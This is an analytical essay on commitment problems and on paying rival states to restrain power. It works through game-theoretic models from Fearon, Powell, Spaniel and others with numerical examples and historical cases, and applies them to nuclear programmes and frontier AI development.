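Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that states worry about a partner's larger gain because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. The larger gain is a threat if the partner could benefit from using force, but harmless if force would do the partner more harm than good. This explains why a government can welcome one neighbour's growth and fear another's. The example of A and B follows Powell's reasoning, since each cares only about what it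 ends up with, and power matters because it changes that amount. Between nuclear powers, the harm a war would do to both sides should reduce the concern, unless one of them expects AI to weaken the other's ability to retaliate.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the terms of the debate, arguing that when states divide something they both want, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other, and any later benefits are a separate dividend. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, some goodwill followed, but China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. For A and B, the prize of 100 is what they divide, and the lower danger is the dividend.

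Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose A and B have 100 units of power each, and a trade deal adds 4 to A and 6 to B. In a dispute between the two, A's share falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent. But if a third state, C, also has 100 units and is outside the deal, A's share of a three-way dispute rises from 33.3 to 33.5 per cent, because A has moved 4 ahead of C and fallen only 2 behind B. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher contends that Snidal's conclusion depends on two inaccurate implicit assumptions.

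Even if Snidal is right about trade, extra rivals make it harder to pay for restraint. Suppose A has 60 units, B and C have 40 each, and they split a prize worth 140 in proportion to their units. If B gives up 20 units, it loses 16.7. A gains only 10, because C gains the other 6.7 without doing anything. A's gain is therefore too small to compensate B unless C contributes. Likewise, if the United States paid a third country to restrain its AI development, China could benefit without paying anything.

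### Trade that finances a rival's forces

Joanne Gowa applied similar reasoning to trade. Trade lets a country use its workers and capital more efficiently, and its government can spend some of the savings on its armed forces. Trade with an ally therefore improves a country's security and trade with an adversary harms it, but the firms doing the trading have no reason to consider this harm. In 1993 Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this on eighty years of data beginning in 1905. They found that alliances had a large effect on trade between countries, and a stronger one when the world was divided into two blocs.

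Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, replies that the other state can arm too. If trade gives A 4 and B 6, and B spends 30 per cent of its gain (1.8) on weapons, A can match that and still be 2.2 better off. Matching costs A more than it gained only if B spends over two-thirds of its gain on weapons. States rarely spend close to that share of their ordinary trade gains on weapons, since world military spending in 2024 was about 2.5 per cent of output. But a payment is riskier than trade, because the payer earns nothing from the transfer itself and the money goes straight to a government that can spend all of it on arms.

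Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, worked out when a country should refuse to trade with a rival. In their model, two countries at peace divide their income between consumption, saving and arms, knowing that they may later come into conflict. If they do, they pool their savings and divide them according to how well each has armed. The poorer country saves a smaller share of its income and spends a larger share on arms, because it could win some of the richer one's savings. It also gains more from trade relative to its size. If the difference in wealth is large enough, the richer country does better by not trading, and a higher risk of conflict makes this more likely. Otherwise, trade is the best policy for both.

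In the same model, a gift of wealth from outside to the poorer country can benefit both countries, but only if they were fairly equal to begin with. If the richer country had to pay for the gift itself, it would need an even better reason to want it.

### When states trade with rivals and help them

Governments often decide that the benefits of dealing with a rival are worth the risk. Trade between Britain and Germany nearly doubled between 1900 and 1913, although by 1912 Britain was explicitly preparing for a possible war. German industry, which was building a fleet to challenge the Royal Navy, imported raw materials from British colonies and borrowed from London banks. British shipbuilders relied on German sheet metal. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, the British government believed it gained substantially in absolute terms, and Treasury officials thought that disrupting the trade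 would damage Britain's own war effort even after fighting began.

The United States made a different choice about Japan, which needed American goods far more than the United States needed Japanese ones. In the late 1930s Japan imported 90 per cent of its petroleum, two-thirds of that from the United States. After Japan invaded French Indochina in 1940, the United States moved towards a total embargo because it judged that the damage to its own economy would be limited. Japan, faced with losing its oil, attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

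Cutting off a rival may therefore make it more dangerous, and Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, gives this as one reason to keep trading. Another is that a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less when there are several major powers and their alliances can shift. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, show that trade between two adversaries can even reduce each one's incentive to arm, because arming affects the prices at which they trade.

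Liberman predicted that security worries about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. Growing trade between the United States and China supported this prediction for two decades. It now holds for most goods but not for the most advanced AI chips, which the United States has restricted since 2022. The United States had export controls against the Soviet bloc by 1949, and its allies began relaxing theirs in 1954, once the fear of a direct war had passed. Governments seem to restrict trade most when war looks likely and the goods would add directly to a rival's power.

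States also give aid to rivals. From 1995 the United States sent food to North Korea during a famine, although the two countries had never signed a peace treaty. Food is harder to turn into weapons than cash, but it can still free up money for weapons. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found that North Korea cut its commercial food imports as the aid arrived, and that in 1999 it bought 40 MiG-21 fighters from Kazakhstan. The jets were a 1950s design and hardly changed the military balance with the United States, so the donors could reasonably accept the risk to save lives. AI chips or frontier models, which some benefit-sharing proposals would offer, carry a greater risk because the recipient could use them against the donor directly.

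## Why promised payments lose their backing once power is given up

So far, A and B have kept every promise they made, although nobody could have forced them to. The third premise of the case against cash is that a real rival would often stop paying once the other state had given up power in return for the money.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tried to explain why governments fight even though war harms both sides. Two governments that know roughly how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and avoid the harm. Suppose A and B now have 100 to divide in every period. Their power would still secure 60 for A and 40 for B, but fighting would take 10 from each, leaving A with 50 and B with 30. Both would do at least as well as in war under any peaceful division that gives B between 30 and 50.

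Fearon argued that an explanation of war has to show what keeps states from agreeing on a division like this. It isn't enough to say that nothing stops them from using force. One obstacle is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and can gain by misrepresenting them. Another is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

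Fearon also considered whether wars happen because the thing in dispute, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but found this explanation less convincing, partly because a side payment can usually compensate the loser. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further, arguing that even in these disputes the obstacle is a promise that nobody can enforce. Two states that both want an indivisible island could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, but the loser of the draw could then refuse to hand over the island.

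Powell showed step by step how a change in power can ruin a bargain. Suppose the dispute between A and B will last ten periods, and A's power is growing.

1. If B fights now, it can lock in 30 a period, or 300 in all.
2. From the second period on, A will be strong enough to secure 80 a period by fighting.
3. Whatever A promises today, it won't settle for less than 80 then. B can therefore count on at most 20 in each of the nine later periods.
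4. The most that A can credibly offer is the whole 100 now and 20 in each later period, which comes to 280. B does better by fighting while it still can.

If A's growing power would secure it only 70 a period, A could credibly offer 370 and there would be no war. The size and speed of the shift make the difference. Let T be the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, and let M be what a state can secure by fighting. Bargaining fails if A's M rises from one period to the next by more than T minus the current M of both states. In the example, T is 1,000 and the two states can secure 500 and 300, so peace saves them 200. A's M rises by 220 in the first case and by 130 in the second. (Powell's full version also allows for states valuing later income less.)

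The problem in this example arises even though neither side is lying and each knows the other's strength and aims. B need only expect worse peace terms later, not an invasion. German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Austria and Germany could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise.

### Paying for disarmament all at once

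In these examples, power shifts because one state grows faster than another. In a bargain over restraint, the agreement itself shifts power, and either side can avoid the shift by not signing. A commitment problem here therefore usually leads B to keep its capability, without a war.

Suppose A now wants B to disarm completely, after which B could secure nothing. B could not enforce later payments, so before it disarms it needs to receive everything it stands to lose, which is 30 for each period. Suppose also that A can hand over at most 100 at once, the total to be divided in one period.

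| Periods the dispute will last | Payment B needs | What A gains if B disarms | Can A pay at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 | 150 | Yes |
| 4 | 120 | 200 | No |
| 10 | 300 | 500 | No |

A's gain is larger than B's loss in every row because a deal avoids the cost of conflict. But from the fourth period on, the deal fails because A cannot raise the money in time.

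The price does have a ceiling if B cares less about the distant future. If B values each period's income 10 per cent less than the last, the price of a dispute that never ends is 300, the same as for a ten-period dispute without discounting. For a payment of 100 to be enough, B would have to discount the future by 30 per cent a period. A ruler who expects to lose office soon might do so, but a government worried about its country's long-term survival probably wouldn't.

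Borrowing is a better solution. A could borrow 300, pay B in full and repay the loan from the 500 it gains. Its lenders can refuse it new loans or try to seize its assets abroad, so A has a reason to repay them even though B is disarmed. Rich governments can borrow a lot. North Korea's demand of $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles would have come to $20 billion over twenty years, which the United States could easily have borrowed. Credit would run short only if the power for sale were worth a large share of the buyer's economy, as some people expect of frontier AI.

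Paying in advance also moves the risk from B to A. Once B has the money, it may secretly or suddenly return to the forbidden capability, a move arms controllers call breakout. A neutral bank could hold the money and release it in stages, but this works only if neither government can pressure the bank.

### Promising to pay in instalments

A could instead promise to pay B 30 each period for as long as the dispute lasts. This costs less at the start, but once B has disarmed, A can save 30 by missing a payment and B can do nothing about it. Promising more doesn't help, because A then saves more by breaking the promise. Instalments have better backing if B can rebuild what it gave up, because A then risks losing B's disarmament if it stops paying.

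A might also keep paying to protect its reputation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar promise, a US assurance to rivals that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that reputation alone would make such a promise credible. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seems to benefit. Foreign governments can usually respond to a broken promise in later dealings, but a large enough US lead in AI might leave them with little influence. Leaders also change, and one who never wanted to dominate other countries may start to want it when it becomes possible.

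A financial penalty for breaking the promise could also become too small to deter a government. Patell and Guest point out that if AI greatly speeds up growth, sums that look very large today may later seem trivial. Suppose a government deposits 1 per cent of its annual output, which it will forfeit if it stops paying. After ten years of growth at 30 per cent a year, the deposit would be worth only about 0.07 per cent of annual output.

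But the same growth would make the instalments easier to afford. A country that has become fourteen times richer may have little reason to withhold a fixed sum from its neighbour. A would be seriously tempted to break its word only if it could gain much more than the saved instalment, for instance by dictating terms to a disarmed B on other matters.

B doesn't have to be certain that A will pay, either. In the example, A can afford to promise up to 50 a period, and B needs 30. If A promises the full 50 and will either always pay or never pay, B gains on average from signing as long as it thinks the chance of payment is above 60 per cent. A cautious government would want better odds when its safety is at stake. Patell and Guest similarly think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure how much power AI will bring or how the United States would use it.

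If states cannot reassure each other, the result may be war and not only a failed treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any one state develops superintelligence. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that commitment problems affect how people bargain. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment testing the idea that, if bargaining is costless, people will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed. Players did better when they had more ways to bind themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. Laboratory players risk far less than governments, so the experiment supports the logic of the commitment problem more than any estimate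 of its size.

### Giving up power in small steps

The payment of 300 is a problem partly because B disarms all at once. If B can give up its power in stages, A can buy all of it over three periods without borrowing. In the first period, A hands over the whole 100. A still owes B 200, so B keeps enough power to secure about 22 in each of the nine periods left. After a second payment of 100, B keeps enough to secure 12.5 in each of the eight periods left, and after a third it disarms completely. At every stage, B's remaining power is just enough to secure what A still owes it. A also does better by continuing to pay than by fighting, because it then keeps the whole 100 in each of the last seven periods.

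A buyer might prefer to take each slice without paying for it. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this case with two states that share some territory. In each period, state A proposes a new division, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory for good. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each concession B makes weakens it in later rounds.

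For example, suppose the territory yields 100 a period, B holds 40 per cent of it, and B also has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. Both states value each period's income at 10 per cent less than the previous period's, so holding the whole territory for ever is worth 1,000. A war costs B 100, so fighting now is worth 400 − 100 = 300 to B. If A demands 1 per cent of the territory, B can give in, collect 39 this period and fight next period with a 39 per cent chance of winning. Fighting next period is worth 261 today, so giving in is also worth 300, and B has no reason to fight now. B would fight over a demand for 2 per cent, because giving in would be worth only 290.

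A therefore takes 1 per cent in every period, and after forty periods B has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, B would give up 10 per cent at once and nothing after that. Because B knows that each concession weakens it, it yields less at a time but loses more in the end.

The concessions stop by themselves under what scholars call defence dominance, where extra territory adds little to a state's military strength. Suppose each additional 1 per cent of territory raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and equal holdings still give equal chances. A's demands then shrink, and the division settles towards 70 per cent for A. With the remaining 30 per cent, B still has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, so A can't safely ask for more.

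Under offence dominance, extra territory adds a lot to military strength. If each additional 1 per cent of territory raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, each of A's early demands is larger than the one before, and B loses everything in the twelfth period. Fearon showed that this contrast holds even if A doesn't make all the proposals. Any bargaining procedure in which either state can choose to fight gives the same result, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction and doesn't start too close to a tipping point.

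AI could resemble either case. If a small lead lets a state develop better AI faster, as Patell and Guest think possible, a state that gives up a little capability could keep falling further behind. If followers can copy the leader cheaply, a small concession may do little lasting harm.

### When power changes in one jump

Small steps keep the peace in Fearon's model because B can always find a concession small enough that B prefers it to war. This is no longer true if even the smallest concession causes a large loss of power, as when a strip of land contains the only mountain pass.

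Suppose A and B each hold half of a territory worth 1,000, but A has better weapons and a 65 per cent chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 100. Fighting is worth 550 to A, more than the 500 its half is worth, so A will fight unless B gives up some land. But any land B gives up includes a pass that would raise A's chance of winning to 85 per cent. B could then expect less than 95 in total, compared with 250 if it fights now, so it fights. Both would do better with a permanent division of 60 to 40, worth 600 to A and 400 to B, but they can't reach it because A would demand more as soon as it held the pass.

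Finland faced a choice like this in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands were worth little, but the Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use any advantage he gained to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can lead to war if both states care enough about the future. Powell found that a small jump does not lead to war if war destroys a fixed share of what the two sides are fighting over and the state that is content with the present division makes the offers. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points can lead to war. But if the dissatisfied state makes the offers, even a tiny jump can still lead to war.

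The largest jump in power anyone has proposed AI could bring is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others and keep that position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide one, because the state would also have to make itself almost safe from nuclear retaliation. But a government that believed it was possible would have a reason to refuse even a small cut in its own programme.

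### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, the main theoretical reply to this argument, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the two sides can't negotiate over a rival's growing strength if that strength is the problem. A rising state could scrap some weapons or pull its troops back from the border. It would then be unable to exploit its rival later, so it wouldn't need its rival's trust.

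In his model, two states bargain over two periods. When they can divide only territory, a large enough expected shift in power leads to war. When they can also divide a stock of military capabilities, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would have been. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither state could improve on by changing only its own. Large shifts in power therefore cannot explain war between two states unless something also stopped them from negotiating over power.

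This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a rising power and a declining one are bound to fight. It is a weaker reply to the third premise, because the offer that prevents war in Chadefaux's proof leaves each state with the capabilities it started with and gives each a share of territory to match, so B keeps its weapons. The result is encouraging for reciprocal restraint, since it shows that two states can agree to preserve a balance of power, but it doesn't show that one state can pay the other to disarm alone.

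Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which bargaining over power can fail even to keep the peace.

States cannot divide some capabilities. A state's first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its position in one step, so its rivals can't ask it to settle for half the effect. Training, morale and knowledge are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this second problem matters less than it seems, because knowledge wins few wars without equipment, and states can bargain over the equipment. The same may be true of AI, because engineers keep their knowledge of how to train a model but need chips to use it.

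**Benefits that also produce power.** Chadefaux's peaceful result assumes that the things states enjoy are separate from the things they fight with, but land and money are used for both. A rising state may therefore have to give up income today to reassure its rival, and whether it does depends on its patience. Suppose the concession costs 20 now and peace brings the rising state 30 next year. If it values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, peace is worth 27 and it concedes. At 50 per cent, peace is worth only 15 and it refuses. A more patient rival, worried about its future, may then attack.

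Fearon's 1996 model didn't produce this kind of war because both states in it were equally patient. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair might be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, since autocrats should in theory be more patient, but he admits that patience is hard to measure. His example is China, which might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Frontier AI raises the same difficulty because it is useful to both companies and armies.

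A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against the others. Suppose state B would lose 10 in a war with state C. B can avoid the war by giving up weapons to reassure C, but would then lose 15 in its dispute with state A. B does better to fight C. Chadefaux's three-state model leaves out alliances, which could make such a concession safer.

**Domestic politics**

In 1930, Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted limits on the navy, which many right-wing politicians and army officers saw as a betrayal. A gunman shot him later that year. A state also can't guarantee what its next government will do, so its rival may doubt a disarmament schedule that runs for many years.

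Powell adds that a government may reject a deal that would benefit its country if the deal threatens its own hold on power. Suppose the faction in office takes 70 per cent of the country's resources and the opposition gets 30 per cent. Without a deal, the country has resources worth 90 and the government has an 80 per cent chance of staying in office, so its faction expects about 56. With a deal, the country has 100, but the government's chance of staying in office falls to 50 per cent and its faction expects only 50. The opposition would gain enough from the deal to compensate the government, but once in office it would have no reason to pay. Powell uses this reasoning to explain why some governments choose war, and it would apply equally to a government choosing between a foreign payment and its country's AI programme.

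### What states have traded for power

Chadefaux lists many historical cases of bargaining over power. In most, states offset one concession of power with another. Some were mutual limits on weapons, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In 2002 India and Pakistan both withdrew troops from their border. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that none of them could rearm unnoticed. The authority could fine a member but could not force it to obey.

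States have also held back without any bargain. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of the French navy to about two-thirds of Britain's strength, to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux argues that such quiet restraint is common but leaves few records. That may be right, but the lack of records also makes the claim hard to test. Unilateral gestures don't always last. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to stay ten kilometres back from the German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order, and war came within days.

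The first partition of Poland, in 1772, is the clearest case of compensation. By the end of 1769, Russia had taken Moldavia and Wallachia from the Ottoman Empire, which brought its army close to Austria's eastern border. The Austrian minister Kaunitz said his country could not remain passive while Russia destroyed the balance of power. Russia looked to Poland, which was too divided to resist, to make up Austria's relative loss. Russia, Austria and Prussia each took part of its territory.

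Austria received land, with people to tax and recruit, and could defend it with its own army, so it didn't have to rely on Russia to send a payment every year. The Poles lost that land, and over the next 23 years the same three neighbours, Austria, Prussia and Russia, divided up the rest of their country.

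## When continuing payments can hold a bargain together

Unlike Austria, which was compensated with Polish land, a state compensated with annual payments has to give the payer a reason to keep sending them. In the lump-sum example, B could not do this because it had disarmed for good. If B can rearm, the third premise, that nothing backs promised payments once the recipient's power is gone, looks much weaker.

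### Paying a state that can rebuild

A and B still have 100 to divide each period. B has disarmed, and A pays it 30 and keeps 70. Suppose B could rebuild its forces in one period at a cost of 50. It could then secure 30 a period by its own strength, and A would have only 60, because the armed stand-off would waste the other 10. So even after paying B, A gains 10 a period from B's restraint.

If A stops paying, it saves 30 in the one period B takes to rebuild, then is 10 worse off in each later period. A therefore does better to keep paying if more than three periods remain after B has rebuilt. A should take the threat of rebuilding seriously, because B would recover the cost of 50 within two periods. While the payments arrive, B has no reason to spend that 50, since rebuilding would only secure what it already gets.

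If B takes five periods to rebuild, A saves 150 before B can respond, and A will regret stopping only if the dispute lasts more than fifteen periods after that. Impatience makes the problem worse. Suppose the dispute never ends, but A values each period's income at 10 per cent less than the one before. A then keeps paying if B needs one or two periods to rebuild, and stops if B needs three.

Continuing payments can therefore hold a bargain together when the recipient could quickly resume what it was paid to stop. For AI, this depends on how fast a state could restart a halted programme.

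A known end date can ruin a bargain even if B can rebuild quickly. A would stop paying shortly before the end, when B would have too little time left to rebuild and make A regret stopping. B would foresee this and rebuild beforehand, so A would have less reason to pay earlier, and the bargain could unravel back to the start. Governments rarely know when a rivalry will end, but they often write expiry dates into agreements.

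### Spaniel's model of concessions for restraint

In 2009 President Obama urged Iran to accept concessions in return for ending its nuclear programme. The political scientist William Spaniel recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he set out to write a paper showing that power politics would doom the idea, but reached the opposite conclusion when he worked through the mathematics.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a declining state and a rising state that bargain repeatedly, with no final period. The rising state can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would improve what it gets from then on. The outcome depends on how much the weapons cost and on whether the declining state would start a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

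The numbers for A and B illustrate all three results if both states value each period's income at 10 per cent less than the last. Securing 30 a period from the next period on is worth 270 to B today. If A lets B build, A can keep the whole 100 this period and 60 in each later period, which is worth 640 today.

| Range in Spaniel's model | Example | What A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive war is credible | Attacking B is worth 800 to A, more than the 640 from letting it build | Nothing, because B dares not build |
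| Building costs too much | Weapons cost B 300 and bring it 270 | Nothing, because B would not build anyway |
| Neither of these holds | Weapons cost B 50, and attacking is worth only 500 to A | About 24 a period |

In the last row, building weapons would be worth 270 − 50 = 220 to B, the same as payments of about 24 per period starting next period. B accepts less than the 30 per period it could secure with weapons because it avoids the cost of building them. If A stops paying, B builds the weapons, and both lose the savings they were sharing.

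A concession in this model need not be cash. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) describes it as a better division, in every period, of whatever the two states dispute, such as a border, a trade preference or a council seat. According to Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Italy used the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s to seek more military assistance from the United States, and Japan used it to seek the return of Okinawa. The model supports continuing benefits in general but does not show that money works as well as other benefits. Cash is among the easiest benefits to cut off, which helps A punish cheating but makes B more anxious about relying on it.

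Surprisingly, a would-be nuclear state can gain when weapons become more expensive to build. Suppose the stand-off wasted nothing, so that A would keep 70 a period against an armed B. If weapons cost B 20, A would have to pay almost 28 a period to keep B from arming. A does slightly better by taking the whole 100 now and living with an armed B afterwards, which leaves B with 250. If weapons cost 30, the required payment falls below 27 and A is willing to make it. B then gets a stream of payments worth 267, and A gains a little too.

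### When the option to build will disappear

Under Spaniel's theory, the third premise still holds in one important case. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, also called *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel gave two main reasons why states build weapons even when both sides would prefer an available bargain. The first is uncertainty about what the other side can do or has already done. The second is that a state may expect to lose the ability to build, and the concessions along with it, so it builds while it can.

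A state can lose the option to build weapons even if it keeps all its factories. If its rival is too exhausted to fight today but will soon recover, the threat of preventive war will return and the rival will stop making concessions. Spaniel uses this kind of war exhaustion to explain the early nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

More than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and Spaniel's *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) argues that agreements explain the gap. That seems too strong, since two of the model's three ranges produce restraint with no payment. Duck of Minerva's post more carefully presents such bargains as an overlooked explanation, without calling them the most important one.

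Other research partly supports this reasoning. Jones and co-authors followed states through the stages of starting, completing and abandoning nuclear weapons programmes. They found that latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without yet having one, makes a state more likely to give up its programme, because it could easily restart. But latency also makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, so leaving a recipient able to restart quickly carries a risk. *Cooperative Counterproliferation with Allies and Rivals* compares nuclear negotiations with South Korea and Iran, and finds that promises of ongoing cooperation worked better than one-time rewards. This is the opposite of what the third premise implies, though two countries are too few to settle the matter.

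### Why deals come early or late

In 2018 Bas and Coe concluded that states can make a deal over a nuclear programme only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when outsiders believe it is close to success.

A few invented numbers show how a gap can open in the middle. A deal holds if the state would lose more from the punishment its rival would actually carry out than it would gain by cheating.

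| Stage of the programme | Gain from cheating | Credible punishment | Does a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | Sanctions, costing 10 | Yes |
| Middle | 20 | Sanctions, costing 10 | No |
| Late | 30 | Immediate conflict, costing 40 | Yes |

According to Bas and Coe, a late deal also has to be more generous than an early one, even though a harsher threat backs it. A state may therefore refuse an early deal and wait for a better one. Suppose an early deal is worth 100 to a state and a late one 160, and the extra work on the programme costs 40. The state gains 20 by waiting. But if there is a 15 per cent risk that its rival will attack and leave it with nothing, waiting is worth only 96 on average after the cost of the work, so the state would do better to accept the early deal.

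When Bas and Coe tested their predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes, they found support for them. But they had few cases to draw on. By Volpe's count, only a few dozen states have ever built the facilities needed to make material for a bomb, and fewer still have bargained over them. The test also depends on judging what a rival believed about a programme at the time, which is difficult because intelligence estimates were often wrong.

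Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, proposes offering substantial political, economic and military assistance to American allies that might enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, in return for doing neither. Both activities are legal for power stations but can also yield material for bombs. Volpe thinks such offers are likely to succeed only at the earliest technical stage. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and Jordan looked like promising candidates, but Japan and South Korea did not, because their civil nuclear programmes were already mature and would be hard or expensive to trade away.

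The disagreement with Bas and Coe is smaller than it looks. The late deals they describe depend on a threat of immediate conflict, so only the early deals remain in Japan's case, because the United States is not going to threaten Japan with war over a reprocessing plant.

Volpe's earlier work identifies a more serious difficulty for continuing payments. As a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more frightening, but its promise to hold back becomes harder to believe. Volpe therefore thinks a state's bargaining position is best when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology, and that further progress brings diminishing returns. In the example, A's promise to keep paying is credible because B could rebuild quickly. But B could then also rebuild before A notices, which makes B's own promise doubtful, and a stable bargain needs both promises to be credible.

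### Paying a state whose motives are hidden

A payer may not know whether the other state wants weapons. In Benson and Wen's *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (2010), state B is either "motivated" and values nuclear weapons highly, or "normal", in which case it gets nothing from keeping them and poses no threat. State A, the potential payer, cannot see B's type or whether B has armed. A must either attack or make an offer, which may be zero. An offer might include money, security assurances, diplomatic recognition or civilian nuclear technology.

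Benson and Wen found that B cannot secure a payment by always arming. If A were sure to pay, B would skip the expense of arming and take the money anyway. But A has no reason to pay a state that it knows is unarmed, so A will make an offer only if it is unsure whether B has armed.

Suppose B is equally likely to be motivated or normal. A motivated B values the weapons at 20, and A would suffer 60 from living with them. Attacking costs A 30 if B is armed and 10 if it is not. B then arms half the time on average, so attacking costs A 20 on average, the same as buying off a motivated B. If arming costs B 5 and the weapons would be worth 20 to it in a war, A attacks a quarter of the time and pays 20 the rest. A normal B would have given up its weapons for nothing, but it also collects the 20 because A cannot tell the two types apart.

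With these numbers, the offers stop if a motivated B values weapons at more than 30. Benson and Wen use this to explain why the United States offered inducements to North Korea in the 1990s but apparently none to India. American officials worried more about a North Korean bomb than an Indian one, and India wanted its weapons so badly that the inducements needed to stop it would have been too large to be worth offering. By then American intelligence estimated that India had enough material for 20 to 25 weapons. Benson and Wen place Israel in the same group as India.

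The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured how much each government wanted the bomb. Without that measurement, analysts can easily conclude in hindsight that a state which received no offer wanted it most. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 despite the inducements, so it may have wanted the bomb more than the comparison assumes.

In a follow-up, Benson and Wen (2012) compared this case of secrecy with one in which inspectors can verify what B has done. They found that inspections made peace and restraint more likely in most circumstances, and that a state can extract no more through ambiguity than it could under inspection. This removes one reason for a government to hide its programme from a potential payer.

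### The incentive to start a programme in order to sell it

If a state can earn money by giving up a programme, other states have a reason to start one. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), using a model developed with Muhammet Bas, found that the chance of a better deal later can undermine an agreement now. This suggests that some states invest in a programme as much to get better terms as to get the weapons. Volpe lists the same danger among the main practical problems of buying out allies.

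The damage can exceed the benefit of the original bargain. After paying B about 24 a period, A still gains about 16 a period from B's restraint. If just one other country that never wanted weapons starts a token programme and demands and gets the same payment, A is worse off than if it had let B build.

The Multilateral Fund faced a version of this problem, since a government could have let companies build CFC factories and then claimed the cost of converting them. The Fund refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after 25 July 1995. A cut-off date is harder to enforce for weapons programmes. A fund can refuse to pay for converting a late factory and accept a little more damage to the ozone layer, but a government that sees a rival start a weapons programme after the deadline still has to decide what to do about it.

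Making the programme more expensive works better. Export controls that raised B's building cost from 50 to 150 would cut the payment B could demand each period from about 24 to about 13, and would make building too expensive for most imitators. Payers can also refuse to deal with states whose threat to build isn't believable, although these states are hard to identify, as Benson and Wen's normal states show. Paying every state that has no programme would remove the reward for starting one, but it would also mean paying many states that were never going to start one.

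Repeated demands may also have a limit. Spaniel and a co-author (2025) modelled a rising state that can arm repeatedly and wins a concession each time. They found that this may end in a "grand bargain", in which the declining state backs a final settlement with a threat of war. This bargain becomes possible under the same conditions as a preventive war, so a government cannot count on getting the bargain without risking the war.

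### When inspection is the larger obstacle

All these bargains depend on A noticing if B rearms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this dependence is the main reason governments make so few such bargains. In their model, which is close to Spaniel's, B may invest in arms, and A rewards B's restraint with more generous offers as long as A detects no cheating.

Coe and Vaynman first suppose that inspectors learn only whether B is arming. The two states then always reach a deal, however large the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspection, A would see cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore makes A no less secure, and it saves both sides the expense of an arms race.

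Real inspectors who check a military base for forbidden missiles also see where its defences are weak. Suppose B gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses rewards worth 20 if A catches it. A then needs at least a 60 per cent chance of catching B to deter it. But suppose also that inspections thorough enough to give A a 50 per cent chance would reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep its word. Then no level of inspection would both deter B and keep A from attacking. A larger reward helps up to a point. If B stood to lose 45, a 40 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, and a deal would be possible.

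Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

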